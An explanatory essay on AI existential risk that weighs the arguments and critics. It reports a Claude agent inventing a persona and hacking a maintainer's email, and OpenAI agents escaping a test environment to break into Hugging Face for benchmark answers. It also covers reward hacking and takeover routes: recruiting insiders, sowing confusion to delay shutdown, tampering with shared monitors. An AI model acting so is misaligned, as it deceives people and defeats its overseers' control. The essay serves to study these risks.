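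Campaigns in the November 2026 midterms used AI on a large scale, but mostly to make ads. In early October, *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) described some examples as weird, many of which didn't disclose their use of AI. Ten days later, the Wesleyan Media Project, which monitors political advertising, had counted 220 ads and at least $137 million in spending (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). More than 70% of the AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and reported that 90% of the ads came from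 Republican-affiliated groups.

These sums are good evidence that campaigns find AI useful, but very weak evidence of its influence on voters. They measure what campaigns paid to run ads made at least partly with AI. Without AI, the campaigns would probably have spent much of that money running conventional ads. The 3,000-fold rise is also less dramatic than it sounds, since it implies that they spent only about $60,000 in 2024. To find out whether the ads worked, researchers would have to compare people who saw them with similar people who saw conventional ads or none.

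We also can't assume that political ads are as persuasive as the conversations in the experiments, because a voter can't argue with an ad. In 2025, conversations with AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message by the same model. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. AI makes ads cheaper to produce, but the spending figures give no evidence that it makes each ad much more convincing. A fabricated video can still deceive people and smear its target without changing the election result, which is partly why some critics consider misinformation a more urgent problem than extinction.

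### Harm to individual users

Changing someone's mind isn't harmful in itself; a doctor does it when she talks a patient out of smoking. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that a person can examine, from manipulation, which gets around the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. On this view, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, and it does further harm if they act against their own interests as a result.

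The Google DeepMind researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Some participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's model Gemini 3 Pro, which was pursuing a hidden goal. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in some conversations, and in others gave it only the goal and a warning not to deceive. Other participants read one-sided information cards instead. Afterwards, everyone made choices, including whether to commit money.

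The model could change beliefs and behaviour, but its success varied between topics and countries. How often it used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how well it succeeded, so a developer can't measure the danger just by counting manipulative phrases in transcripts. Nor does a good result in a test about British politics show that a model is safe for someone in India who wants financial advice.

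The study can't measure how much damage chatbots do to their users, because it would be unethical for researchers to ruin people's finances or health. A short conversation with a stranger is also a poor model of the conversations someone has when they confide in the same chatbot every night for months. That person might trust the chatbot far more, and might already be unwell.

If 300 million people use chatbots regularly and even one in 100,000 is seriously harmed, that is 3,000 people. This would be a grave harm today and a good reason to regulate chatbot companies. But thousands of separate injuries don't give anyone control over the future, so they wouldn't lead to existential catastrophe by themselves.

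### Recruiting allies and spreading confusion

The argument that manipulation could contribute to an existential catastrophe is mostly about power. Paul Christiano made it in his Hinton Lectures, as Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. An AI system trying to undermine human control, for whatever reason, would benefit from human help, because people run the data centres, hold the passwords and can order a shutdown. Christiano thinks such a system could "recruit human allies" or exploit conflicts between people who want different things.

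If a government then tried to shut the system down, the system could create confusion about what was happening. Christiano argues that ordinary people might not know whether an AI was out of control or a government or technology company was abusing it. People who can't agree on who is responsible may not support drastic action against any of them, so the system could gain time without persuading anyone that it should be in charge.

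In the experiments, a model had to move people towards a particular position. Here it would only have to keep them divided, which might be easier, particularly if they are as bad at recognising false claims as Hackenburg's participants were. But a shutdown doesn't need everyone to agree. The officials and engineers who can order one have better information than the public, and confusion might make them act sooner and switch off more than they need to.

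Christiano also gave an example of an AI agent putting pressure on a person. According to Field, Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, while attempting a challenge in a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. When the human maintainer became an obstacle, the agent created a second persona, posing as a user of the product, to make the request look reasonable. It also hacked the maintainer's email, which suggests that it wasn't relying on persuasion alone. The example shows that an AI agent will sometimes try to manipulate people without anyone telling it to, but not that the manipulation was effective.

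A sceptic can answer that changing people's survey answers is far from changing what soldiers, voters or engineers do. Answering a survey carries little risk, whereas a soldier who joins a mutiny risks prison or death, and has officers and comrades who will argue against it. Voters hear from rival campaigns and from their friends. An engineer who gives an AI system forbidden access has to ignore training, colleagues and probably the law. The experiments give this objection some support, since the effects fade within months and the actions tested were low-stakes. It also seems unlikely that a ten-point shift in average opinion would lead thousands of people to betray their employers or countries.

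The reply is that a takeover might need only a few people in key positions rather than thousands, such as someone who can copy a model out of a company's network or someone who decides whether it is safe to release. We can't infer much about the most persuadable person in a group like that from an average effect across the public. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned system could sway the people whose job is to audit it. In a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano imagined a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains. Those few would depend heavily on information from AI systems, and hardly anyone else could check it.

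To see what this reply requires, suppose that 50 engineers each have the necessary access, and that an AI system has a 1% chance of winning over each one. Even such a weak persuader would have about a 40% chance of recruiting at least one engineer if it could approach all of them without consequences. But if each engineer also has a 10% chance of reporting the approach, each attempt is ten times as likely to be reported as to succeed, and the system's chance of finding a recruit before anyone reports it falls to about 9%.

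The numbers are invented, but they show that secrecy matters as much as persuasiveness. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues gives the sceptic some support, because covert persuasion was weak and participants could easily tell that the more effective open chatbot was trying to persuade them. But it persuaded them anyway, so noticing isn't much protection unless people also have a reason to resist or report what they notice. An engineer with security training has such a reason, but someone chatting about basic income doesn't. A system might also be less obvious if it gave slightly misleading advice to a colleague who already relies on it, which none of these experiments tested.

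Christiano is mainly worried about systems far more capable than those in the experiments. In *Paul Christiano*, he told Patel (2026) that there was a reasonable chance of AI "much better than humans at almost everything" within a year. Results from today's chatbots don't settle whether such a system would be a far better recruiter, though the modest gains from making models bigger give some reason for doubt. Companies can make recruitment harder in the meantime, for example by requiring two particular people to agree before a model is copied. If each has an independent 1% chance of giving in, the chance that both do is one in 10,000. But the chances wouldn't be independent if both people relied on the same AI system for advice, and the rule would protect much less if that system had already misled them both.

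## Why might an AI system itself turn against people?

Loss-of-control scenarios don't depend on a terrorist using AI to do harm, so they need another explanation of why a machine would work against the people who built it. Researchers who take the danger seriously mostly have in mind a capable system that pursues a slightly wrong goal and finds people in its way, rather than the machine of most films, which becomes conscious and resents its makers.

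The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split this argument into six claims, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion. These systems will make plans, and will understand the world well enough to see what they could do with more power.
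2. People will have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look useful enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. This will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
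6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith set a deadline of 2070 and put the chance of all six at about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%.

Everything on this list requires a particular kind of misalignment, but none of it requires consciousness or even superintelligence. Misaligned behaviour is competent work towards the wrong end. An AI system that loses its owner's money because it misjudged the market has made a mistake, but it was still trying to do its job. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to stealing from one's employer, as opposed to giving a bad presentation.

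Most misaligned behaviour wouldn't threaten humanity. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of two towns. That could do a lot of harm, but engineers could switch the system off and fix it. The problem becomes much worse if the system works to stop them, a difficulty that doesn't arise even with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up.

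### Would anyone build such a system?

Carlsmith is cautious about the second claim. Translating a document or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require plans or an understanding of power, and a company might do better with many specialised systems than with one general planner. He also thinks people have often been wrong to argue that a machine must do a task the way humans do. Self-driving cars, for example, work with little understanding of what is going on around them.

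He still expects strong incentives, because so much valuable work consists of choosing actions for their consequences, as people do when they run a business, a political campaign or a series of experiments. A company could keep people in charge of the planning and use AI only for individual tasks, but as the systems got faster, the people would slow the work down.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that "goal-directed" covers very different kinds of behaviour. A thermostat is weakly goal-directed, while a perfect maximiser with the same goal might build a mining empire to make sure that the room stayed at 68 degrees. Many useful systems could lie between these extremes. Grace imagines a robot made of many simple reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", that reliably tidies a house but never looks for strange new ways to make it tidier.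 Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways, and they may feel the same about machines.

Events since 2022 have mostly favoured Carlsmith here. Grace could then imagine that demand would mainly be for systems like the GPT and DALL-E of the time, which turn a request into text or an image without trying to bring about any outcome. Developers now train agents to work on long tasks by themselves, and the models that broke into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network spent hours running experiments and building tools. But Grace's subtler point still holds, since an agent can plan for fifteen hours to finish a task without wanting to rearrange the world for the sake of it.

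### Do AI systems want anything?

Many people immediately object that computers don't want things. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), has no doubt that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but he questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, adds that expertise in machine learning doesn't settle the matter. Psychologists and biologists have studied what it takes to have goals or interests, and if we ignore their work, we may project the goals of evolved creatures onto machines that nobody has invented yet.

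The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, used to make a similar argument. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2025. He mainly argued that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill everyone, and he doubted that it had any. He now calls this a "layer-1" argument, one that occurs to people when they first think about a subject and that has a well-known answer.

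By October 2026 Gowers thought it "basically 100%" likely that AI has wants, according to Cheung in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*. He uses "want" to mean only "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", which a system acquires through training. This definition doesn't depend on feelings, and people already speak this way about a cat that scratches at the door without first deciding what it feels.

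Gowers's main evidence is an incident from July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, to get the answers. Headlines said the agents had gone rogue. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, found that experts disagreed about the word. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said that OpenAI had asked for something and the system had done it: "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task. He considered "rogue" fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that a model had developed malicious goals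 of its own.

The two men disagree less than it seems, since neither reading requires malice. They differ over whether a request includes its unstated limits. Suppose someone asks a friend to find her a seat on a full train, and he throws another passenger off. He has, in a sense, done what she asked. But this reading is hardly reassuring, because the loss-of-control argument is about systems that do what people ask by means nobody would have approved.

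Gowers's definition answers the objection that machines have no feelings, but it makes his first conclusion less alarming. A chess program wants to win in this sense, and nobody fears it. As Cheung explains, Gowers treats the probability of extinction as a product of three others:

P(extinction) = P(AI has wants) × P(it wants to kill us, if it has wants) × P(it can, if it wants to)

The first number can be close to 1 only because the definition of a want is so broad. That definition also covers many harmless wants, so it gives no reason to think the second number is high. Most of the dispute is about which wants AI systems will have and how far they will go to satisfy them.

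### Can a very intelligent system have a stupid goal?

Swoboda and colleagues report that Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, expects a superintelligent system to care about human values, such as the value that killing everyone is wrong. The contrary view is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is described in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) as the view that a system's level of intelligence and its final goals are "orthogonal", meaning that they can vary independently. A locksmith, for example, needs the same skill to let a family back into their home as to break into a stranger's, and improving that skill won't make her more honest.

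The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that the existential-risk argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control is about general intelligence, the ability to outdo humans at virtually every mental task, while the claim that intelligence can serve any goal is about instrumental intelligence, skill at achieving whatever goal one has. But a system with superhuman general intelligence, they argue, would also outdo us at ethics, so surely it would see that killing everyone to make paperclips was wrong and change its goal.

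Müller and Cannon consider a superintelligent system whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who believe in the danger readily imagine the system concluding that it can't win if someone turns it off, or even that it should kill all humans to improve its chances, but never that killing all humans would be bad. Müller and Cannon ask why its thinking should stop there.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that the system could think about whether its goal was a good one, but its only standard for judging would be the goal itself. Suppose a machine devoted to making paperclips considers whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It works out that switching would mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. Häggström suspects that people change their goals more easily than such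 a machine would because they are confused about what they want, not because they are more intelligent. He accepts that the matter is less clear if there are objective moral truths.

Häggström seems right that understanding what is wrong is different from caring about it. A good con man, for example, understands honesty very well. But Häggström's machine has a single fixed goal only because he stipulates one. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why it couldn't move beyond making paperclips, Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a true paperclip maximiser. This defends the thesis by definition and reduces it to the claim that a brilliant machine with a terrible goal is possible. How likely such a machine is depends on how AI systems acquire their goals.

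### How training could produce the wrong goals

Developers of modern AI mostly don't write goals into their systems. They score a system's behaviour and adjust the system until it scores well. Carlsmith sees two ways this can go wrong.

The score may be a poor stand-in for what the developers want. This happens with people too. When a government tried to reduce the number of cobras by paying for dead ones, people started breeding cobras. In one AI experiment, researchers rewarded a system for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, and it learned to drive in circles and keep hitting the same blocks. In another, people rated a system on how well it grasped an object, and it learned to hold its hand where it only looked as though it was grasping. Carlsmith admits that such failures are generally easy to fix in weak systems. They get harder to fix as systems improve, because much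 of what makes advanced AI useful is finding solutions that humans wouldn't think of, and human raters can't mark down a trick they don't notice.

Even if the score measures exactly what developers want, the system may learn a different goal that happened to go with a high score during training. If developers train a system to find the exit of a maze, and a green arrow always marks the exit, the system might learn to look for green arrows and go to the wrong place when someone moves the arrow. Similarly, evolution favoured creatures that passed on their genes, but it produced humans who enjoy sex and use birth control. In a computer simulation by Ackley and Littman, evolving agents that could hide from predators in trees became so attached to the trees that older agents starved to death rather than leave.

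A system that understood its own situation would be a harder case, because many different goals would give it a reason to behave well in training. Systems that behave well get deployed and gain influence, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of good goals. Carlsmith doesn't think the problem is hopeless, because the systems that perform best might be the ones that really care about what their developers want, and researchers might learn to read a system's objectives from its internal workings. *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) concentrates on how people could solve the problem.

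Grace suspects that the errors in an AI's values will usually be small. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, because a future that satisfied all of them except our dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace answers that people make this kind of mistake when they write down their values from memory, like a child who draws a face and forgets the nose. AI systems that learn from huge numbers of photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. If they learn values as well as they learn faces, an AI might differ from its users no more than the users differ from one another. Grace makes an exception for systems that only pretend to share our values, since their real goals could be almost anything.

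This is a good reason not to assume that every small error is fatal. But it is much harder to check how a system's values will apply in new situations than to see whether a face has a nose.

In the July incident, for example, Cheung writes that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark, citing a report by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible. If the tasks were spread evenly among the agents, 3,000 to 4,000 of every 10,000 agents had no honest way to succeed. OpenAI had also trained the agents to be very persistent, so those with impossible tasks kept looking for a way to cheat.

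Some people see this only as imperfect training. They think a company that rewards persistence and then sets an impossible test should expect cheating. Others see agents that pursued a goal past every obstacle, in circumstances their developers hadn't foreseen. The two descriptions are compatible, because Carlsmith expects wrong goals to arise from imperfect training. It would be more useful to know whether agents still cheat when someone clearly forbids it. If they stop, better instructions and fairer tests may be enough. If they carry on and hide it, the problem is much closer to the one Carlsmith describes.

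One incident can't settle this or show how often models cheat in ordinary use. OpenAI had loosened the usual safeguards, and a third of the tasks were impossible, which would be rare among tasks from customers. But the problem isn't confined to one company. The Claude agent that invented a second persona to get its code past a human maintainer was also trying to complete a test challenge by means nobody had asked for.

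### Why a harmless goal might lead to power

A woman who wants to open a bakery and a man who wants to sail round the world will both be glad of more money. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with different goals would likewise find some of the same things useful. Bostrom's list of these includes staying in operation, gaining resources, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and developing better technology. Such things are forms of power, almost by definition, because they help with a wide range of goals.

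In a simple example, OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world, rewarding them only for hiding or for finding the hiders. Both teams still learned to take control of the blocks and ramps around them, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away so the seekers couldn't use them. Carlsmith points out that the environment was very simple and nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour.

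Yann LeCun has long denied that we can learn much from such examples about the machines people will really build. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that humans crave power because of how they evolved, and that machines, which don't share that history, would have no natural drive to preserve themselves or dominate others.

Carlsmith answers that the argument never relied on such a drive. A system doesn't need to fear death to work out that it can't finish its task if someone switches it off. A stronger version of LeCun's point is that AI developers, unlike evolution, are trying to prevent ambition, and they might find it fairly easy. Carlsmith takes this seriously. Training will presumably penalise any power-seeking that developers can see, and the grid system might end up never considering such plans, even if it still favoured the wrong town. But he has doubts, because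 the system would have to keep overlooking something that it understood perfectly well and that would help it, which he calls "a delicate dance".

Many people have ambitions but don't especially seek power. Carlsmith thinks this is mostly because power is so hard to get. Few people would devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but nearly everyone would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Grace uses the same fact to argue against the claim that AI systems would seek power. She would like some good romance, and controlling the universe might in theory help, but getting control would be so difficult that the idea is laughable. For an AI system to choose differently, taking over would have to be enormously easier for it than for her. The thesis of instrumental convergence doesn't settle how much easier it would be, which is an empirical question.

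Grace also argues that a takeover makes sense only for a system that cares about the distant future. A player who wants to win a timed chess game, for example, shouldn't spend the game accumulating resources. Carlsmith agrees that short-term goals are safer, but he expects people to want AI for long-term work such as running companies.

The Hugging Face incident weakens the argument that AI systems with short-term goals won't seek power. Carlsmith's 2021 examples of what power-seeking might look like begin with breaking out of a contained environment and hacking. OpenAI's agents did both to pass a test, which is a very modest and short-term goal. This is better evidence for instrumental convergence than a game of hide-and-seek, because it happened in real computer systems and against the developer's wishes. A short-term goal apparently keeps a system from seeking power only if gaining power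 is slow or difficult. But the agents needed access to one company's computers only long enough to find some answers. Getting and keeping power over people is a far bigger undertaking, and the incident gives little sign of how an AI system would come to attempt it.

### From misbehaviour to disempowerment

The fifth claim requires the most of the technology. Grace's sharpest objection to the whole argument, which bears on this claim, is that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from what is good for people, can do things far beyond any individual's ability, and seek power. If the argument worked, it would seem to show that corporations will permanently disempower humanity. They do cause real problems, but hardly anyone expects that. Either the argument leads to false conclusions, or it leaves out whatever makes AI different.

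Carlsmith replies that a corporation differs from an AI system because it consists of people, whose abilities limit what it can do and whose values guide it in important ways. Its staff can refuse orders, go to the police or be bad at their jobs. A fully automated organisation would have none of these limits. This is a good reply, but it makes the fifth claim depend on AI systems being able to operate without people, which requires much more than being very clever.

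Grace doubts that cleverness alone brings much power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The American's advantage comes from a society that has stored up discoveries and learned to cooperate. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. So we shouldn't expect an AI system somewhat more intelligent than von Neumann to outdo humanity by itself. It also won't grow rich by working if its owners keep the money it earns.

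However, there could be many AI systems. Grace accepts that AI would probably be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, and a million cooperating copies would be more like a society than a genius. She thinks AI systems could probably take over if their combined capability matched that of a million of today's civilisations, but probably couldn't if it only slightly exceeded von Neumann's. The argument leaves unclear where between these extremes the danger begins.

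Some researchers expect AI to pass through that range quickly. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, notes that in a single year AI went from never beating the worst professional Go players to never losing to the best. But a Go program can play millions of games against itself, whereas testing a new medicine requires slow trials on patients. Grace also expects some problems, such as long-range weather forecasting, to be too hard for any intelligence.

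*AI Survival Stories* points out that countries keep the peace partly through deterrence, which works because each can hurt the others. People may have no way to deter an AI system vastly more powerful than they are. But a system only somewhat more capable than people would have a lot to lose if it turned against them and failed.

Bensinger and colleagues conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, human extinction is the expected outcome. Grace thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone concludes from this that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely. Her view fits the argument better, because several of the argument's steps depend on quantities that nobody has measured, such as how far a system's goals will be from ours and how much effort and risk a takeover would involve. Those quantities could turn out to be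 large or small.

### Is human weakness the real danger?

Some critics accept that AI could be very dangerous but attribute the danger to people. In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction, these critics argue that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness, selfishness, bad regulation and a tendency to believe the hype. They conclude that, because there are good reasons to correct those failings anyway, there is little need to spend much on studying takeovers by superintelligent machines.

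The July incident fits this account well, and we can see what OpenAI should have done better without a theory of machine goals. The company loosened the safeguards and put the agents in an environment that turned out not to be isolated. Woodward called it "probably slightly reckless" to let them get so far, and Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, thought OpenAI had neither contained nor monitored them particularly well.

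Swoboda and colleagues doubt that all the danger comes from human failings. Researchers working independently might each act sensibly, yet their results could be dangerous when others combine them. A defender of the argument can reply that failing to coordinate is also a human weakness, but by that standard every harm from any technology comes from human weakness, and the claim no longer helps us decide what to do.

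People also need to understand how an AI system might misbehave before they can tell which of their own failings matter. OpenAI said it had added monitoring that evaluates an agent's whole sequence of actions, not just each step separately. That precaution makes sense only if a series of innocent-looking steps could serve an unwanted end, which is the possibility people should study according to the loss-of-control argument. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, said companies had been running tests like OpenAI's for years, and the models were now capable enough for a failed test to damage real systems.

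Swoboda and colleagues add that people may not be able to overcome their weaknesses well enough. Hinton and LeCun both helped invent the technology, but they disagree so completely about the risk that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong.

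## Could it kill everyone?

Suppose an AI system is cleverer than any person and aims to remove humanity as an obstacle to a harmful goal. It would still need a way to kill every one of more than eight billion people, who live on every continent and whose ancestors survived ice ages and the Black Death.

Marcus thinks that people who predict extinction have never answered this properly. He doubts that machines are trying to take over, though he expects superintelligence to arrive eventually. Even if machines were already superintelligent, wanted to take over and couldn't be unplugged, he argues, someone would still have to explain how this would lead to "the complete annihilation of the human species". He accuses the predictors of underestimating humanity and of imagining a war between humans and machines while knowing nothing about how war works. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds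 It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is the best attempt he has seen, but he finds its account of the killing unconvincing. According to a review in Lawfare, the questions the book leaves open include whether such an uprising would succeed.

### Losing to a stronger player

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we can predict who will win without predicting how. We know that an ordinary chess player will lose to Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, but we can't say which moves will beat her, since anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish. On this view, it's a mistake to demand the details of a superintelligence's plan, because any plan a human can think of is probably worse than the one it would use.

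This is a perfectly good way to reason, and in chess we can even put a number on it. If a player's rating is D points below her opponent's, the standard Elo formula predicts that her average score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, will be

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Under the Elo formula, a chess player rated 800 points below their opponent can expect to score about 0.01 per game, or one point in a hundred games. The formula uses no information about openings or tactics. But the ratings come from many recorded games in which both sides started with the same pieces and followed the same rules, and there is no such record of contests between superintelligences and civilisations.

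The two sides might also start with very unequal resources. A grandmaster who would lose an even game to the best chess program has a good chance of winning a slow game if the program starts without its queen. Humanity would start with the power stations, the factories, the soldiers and nearly all the physical labour. Skill also matters more in some games than in others. At noughts and crosses, a superintelligence could do no better than draw with a careful child. War is much more complicated than that, so skill matters a lot, but war also involves hidden information, slow supplies and luck, which chess does not.

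Even if the analogy is sound, it has another limit that people notice less often, which is that it mainly supports a prediction that people would lose control, not that they would all die. Stockfish wins by trapping one king, and it usually leaves plenty of pieces on the board. The Aztec empire fell in 1521 to several hundred Spaniards, many thousands of local allies and smallpox. Its people suffered a catastrophe and lost control of their country, but more than a million Mexicans still speak their language. To get from loss of control to extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares need another premise, which The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises as the claim that such an AI would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect.

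### RAND's three routes

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study that looked for a way AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. They counted only the death of the whole species, and asked whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

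They began with nuclear war. Nine countries have just over 12,000 warheads between them, and the team concluded that even if an AI system launched them all, enough people would probably survive to rebuild the species. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. Fires in the most fuel-rich places on Earth would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. But a disaster smaller than that meteor could still wipe out humans. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, points out that some past cataclysms might have done so if they had happened now.

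The team took engineered pathogens more seriously. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill all but one person in every two million. The team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and that AI could spread it around the world quickly. Infecting everybody would be harder. If a disease that killed everyone it infected missed only 1% of the population, 80 million people would survive.

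Many of those people would be hiding from the disease, so the AI system would have to find them and kill them some other way. By then it would have lost most of the workers who kept its data centres and power stations running. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the team's judgement that this infrastructure "would almost certainly shut down". The team couldn't determine whether pathogens were likely to cause extinction, but couldn't rule it out.

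The last route was to heat the planet. The team thought ordinary climate change wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic made each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its own hypothesis, though it wasn't clear what AI would contribute.

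It would be very hard to do this in secret. To make 300 megatons in ten years, a system would have to run factories that produced 30 million tonnes a year without anyone finding out what the gas was for. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that air samples showed someone was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer. Later work traced much of it to eastern China. If the secret factories stored their gas and leaked 1% of it, the leak would be more than twenty times as large.

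Whatever the route, the team decided that an AI system would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail without all four, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He doesn't think it's absurd to say that AI could one day kill everyone, because developers might build a system with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally.

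This study comes closer than the chess analogy to what Marcus wants. It also supports him in part, because it finds that nuclear war and ordinary climate change, two of the most popular stories about the end of the world, are poor ways to kill everyone. However, the team mostly assessed the routes one at a time. They acknowledge that a capable adversary might combine them, for instance by using nuclear weapons on places that a pathogen had missed, and that a small, weakened population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The study is also limited to methods that three people could analyse in 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a superintelligence wouldn't share that limit. They may be right, but the possibility of an unknown method isn't evidence that one exists.

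### Control takes fewer deaths

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that Vermeer's team measured the wrong thing. Conquerors rarely kill all the people in the territory they want. The bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, then surrendered. An AI system that won control in a similar way could then cause extinction, if that were its goal, by any method and over any length of time.

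One reader complained that this changed the question, because RAND had deliberately studied extinction. That is a fair defence of the study, but the Observatory still found a real gap in it. The team's biggest obstacles to extinction were survivors who hide and fight back, and an AI system that governed those survivors could disarm them, count them and decide who got food.

Rotterdam is a favorable example for this argument, though. German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians during the Blitz, and Britain fought on. The Dutch had already been invaded, and could expect most of the population to survive an occupation. People who believed that surrender meant death would have much less reason to give up, so a system that planned to kill them would have to hide that too. The Dutch government also carried on the war from London, and the occupation ended after five years because other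 countries defeated Germany. An AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe only if nobody could ever defeat the AI.

### Five kinds of scenario

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, set out to answer people who ask "But how?". Andrew Critch is a computer scientist at Berkeley. Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician who, as Gowers recounts, received a Fields Medal in 2026 and at once announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. They sort scenarios by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and give a story for each:

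1. Nobody does. Machines take over the economy, solar panels replace farmland, and people starve.
2. States do. Countries program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically when a rival crosses a line, and small clashes grow into a world war.
3. Institutions do. Robotics companies end up fighting their own governments, and one of them releases pathogens after developing a vaccine for its staff.
4. Individuals do. A group that wants humanity dead rehearses its attack in simulated worlds until the plan has no flaws left.
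5. AI does. A social media system that wants to survive bribes and frightens an employee into copying a more powerful system for it. The two systems win a war with the help of human allies, and later use the survivors as raw material.

Critch and Tsimerman define their categories to cover every possible case, so the list can't be used to judge how likely each one is. It is more useful for choosing precautions. If researchers learned to make AI systems do exactly what their owners want, that would help with the fifth scenario but might barely reduce the risk from the middle three, in which the owners themselves want to kill.

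The stories explain how a conflict starts much better than how it kills everyone. In the fourth, the attackers launch their plan and most or all humans die, but we never learn what the plan was. Marcus complains about this step. "Omnicide" here means the death of all or almost all humans. If 99.9% of people died, Critch and Tsimerman could count it as omnicide, while Vermeer's team would count eight million survivors and say the species had escaped extinction. The fifth story comes closest to literal extinction, in the order the Observatory describes, with control first and extermination later.

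### Would people have time to stop it?

An AI plotting against humanity would give people many chances to notice and step in. It would have to get computing power, money, materials and helpers, and getting each of these leaves traces. If a plan had to get past ten independent checks, each with a 30% chance of stopping it, it would get past all ten only about 3% of the time.

But the checks might not be independent. Suppose there is also a one-in-five chance that the system has tampered with monitoring software that all ten rely on, so that none of them works. The plan's chance of success rises to about 22%, and most of that comes from the tampering. The figures are invented, but they show why the number of opportunities to intervene matters less than whether a single failure could remove them all.

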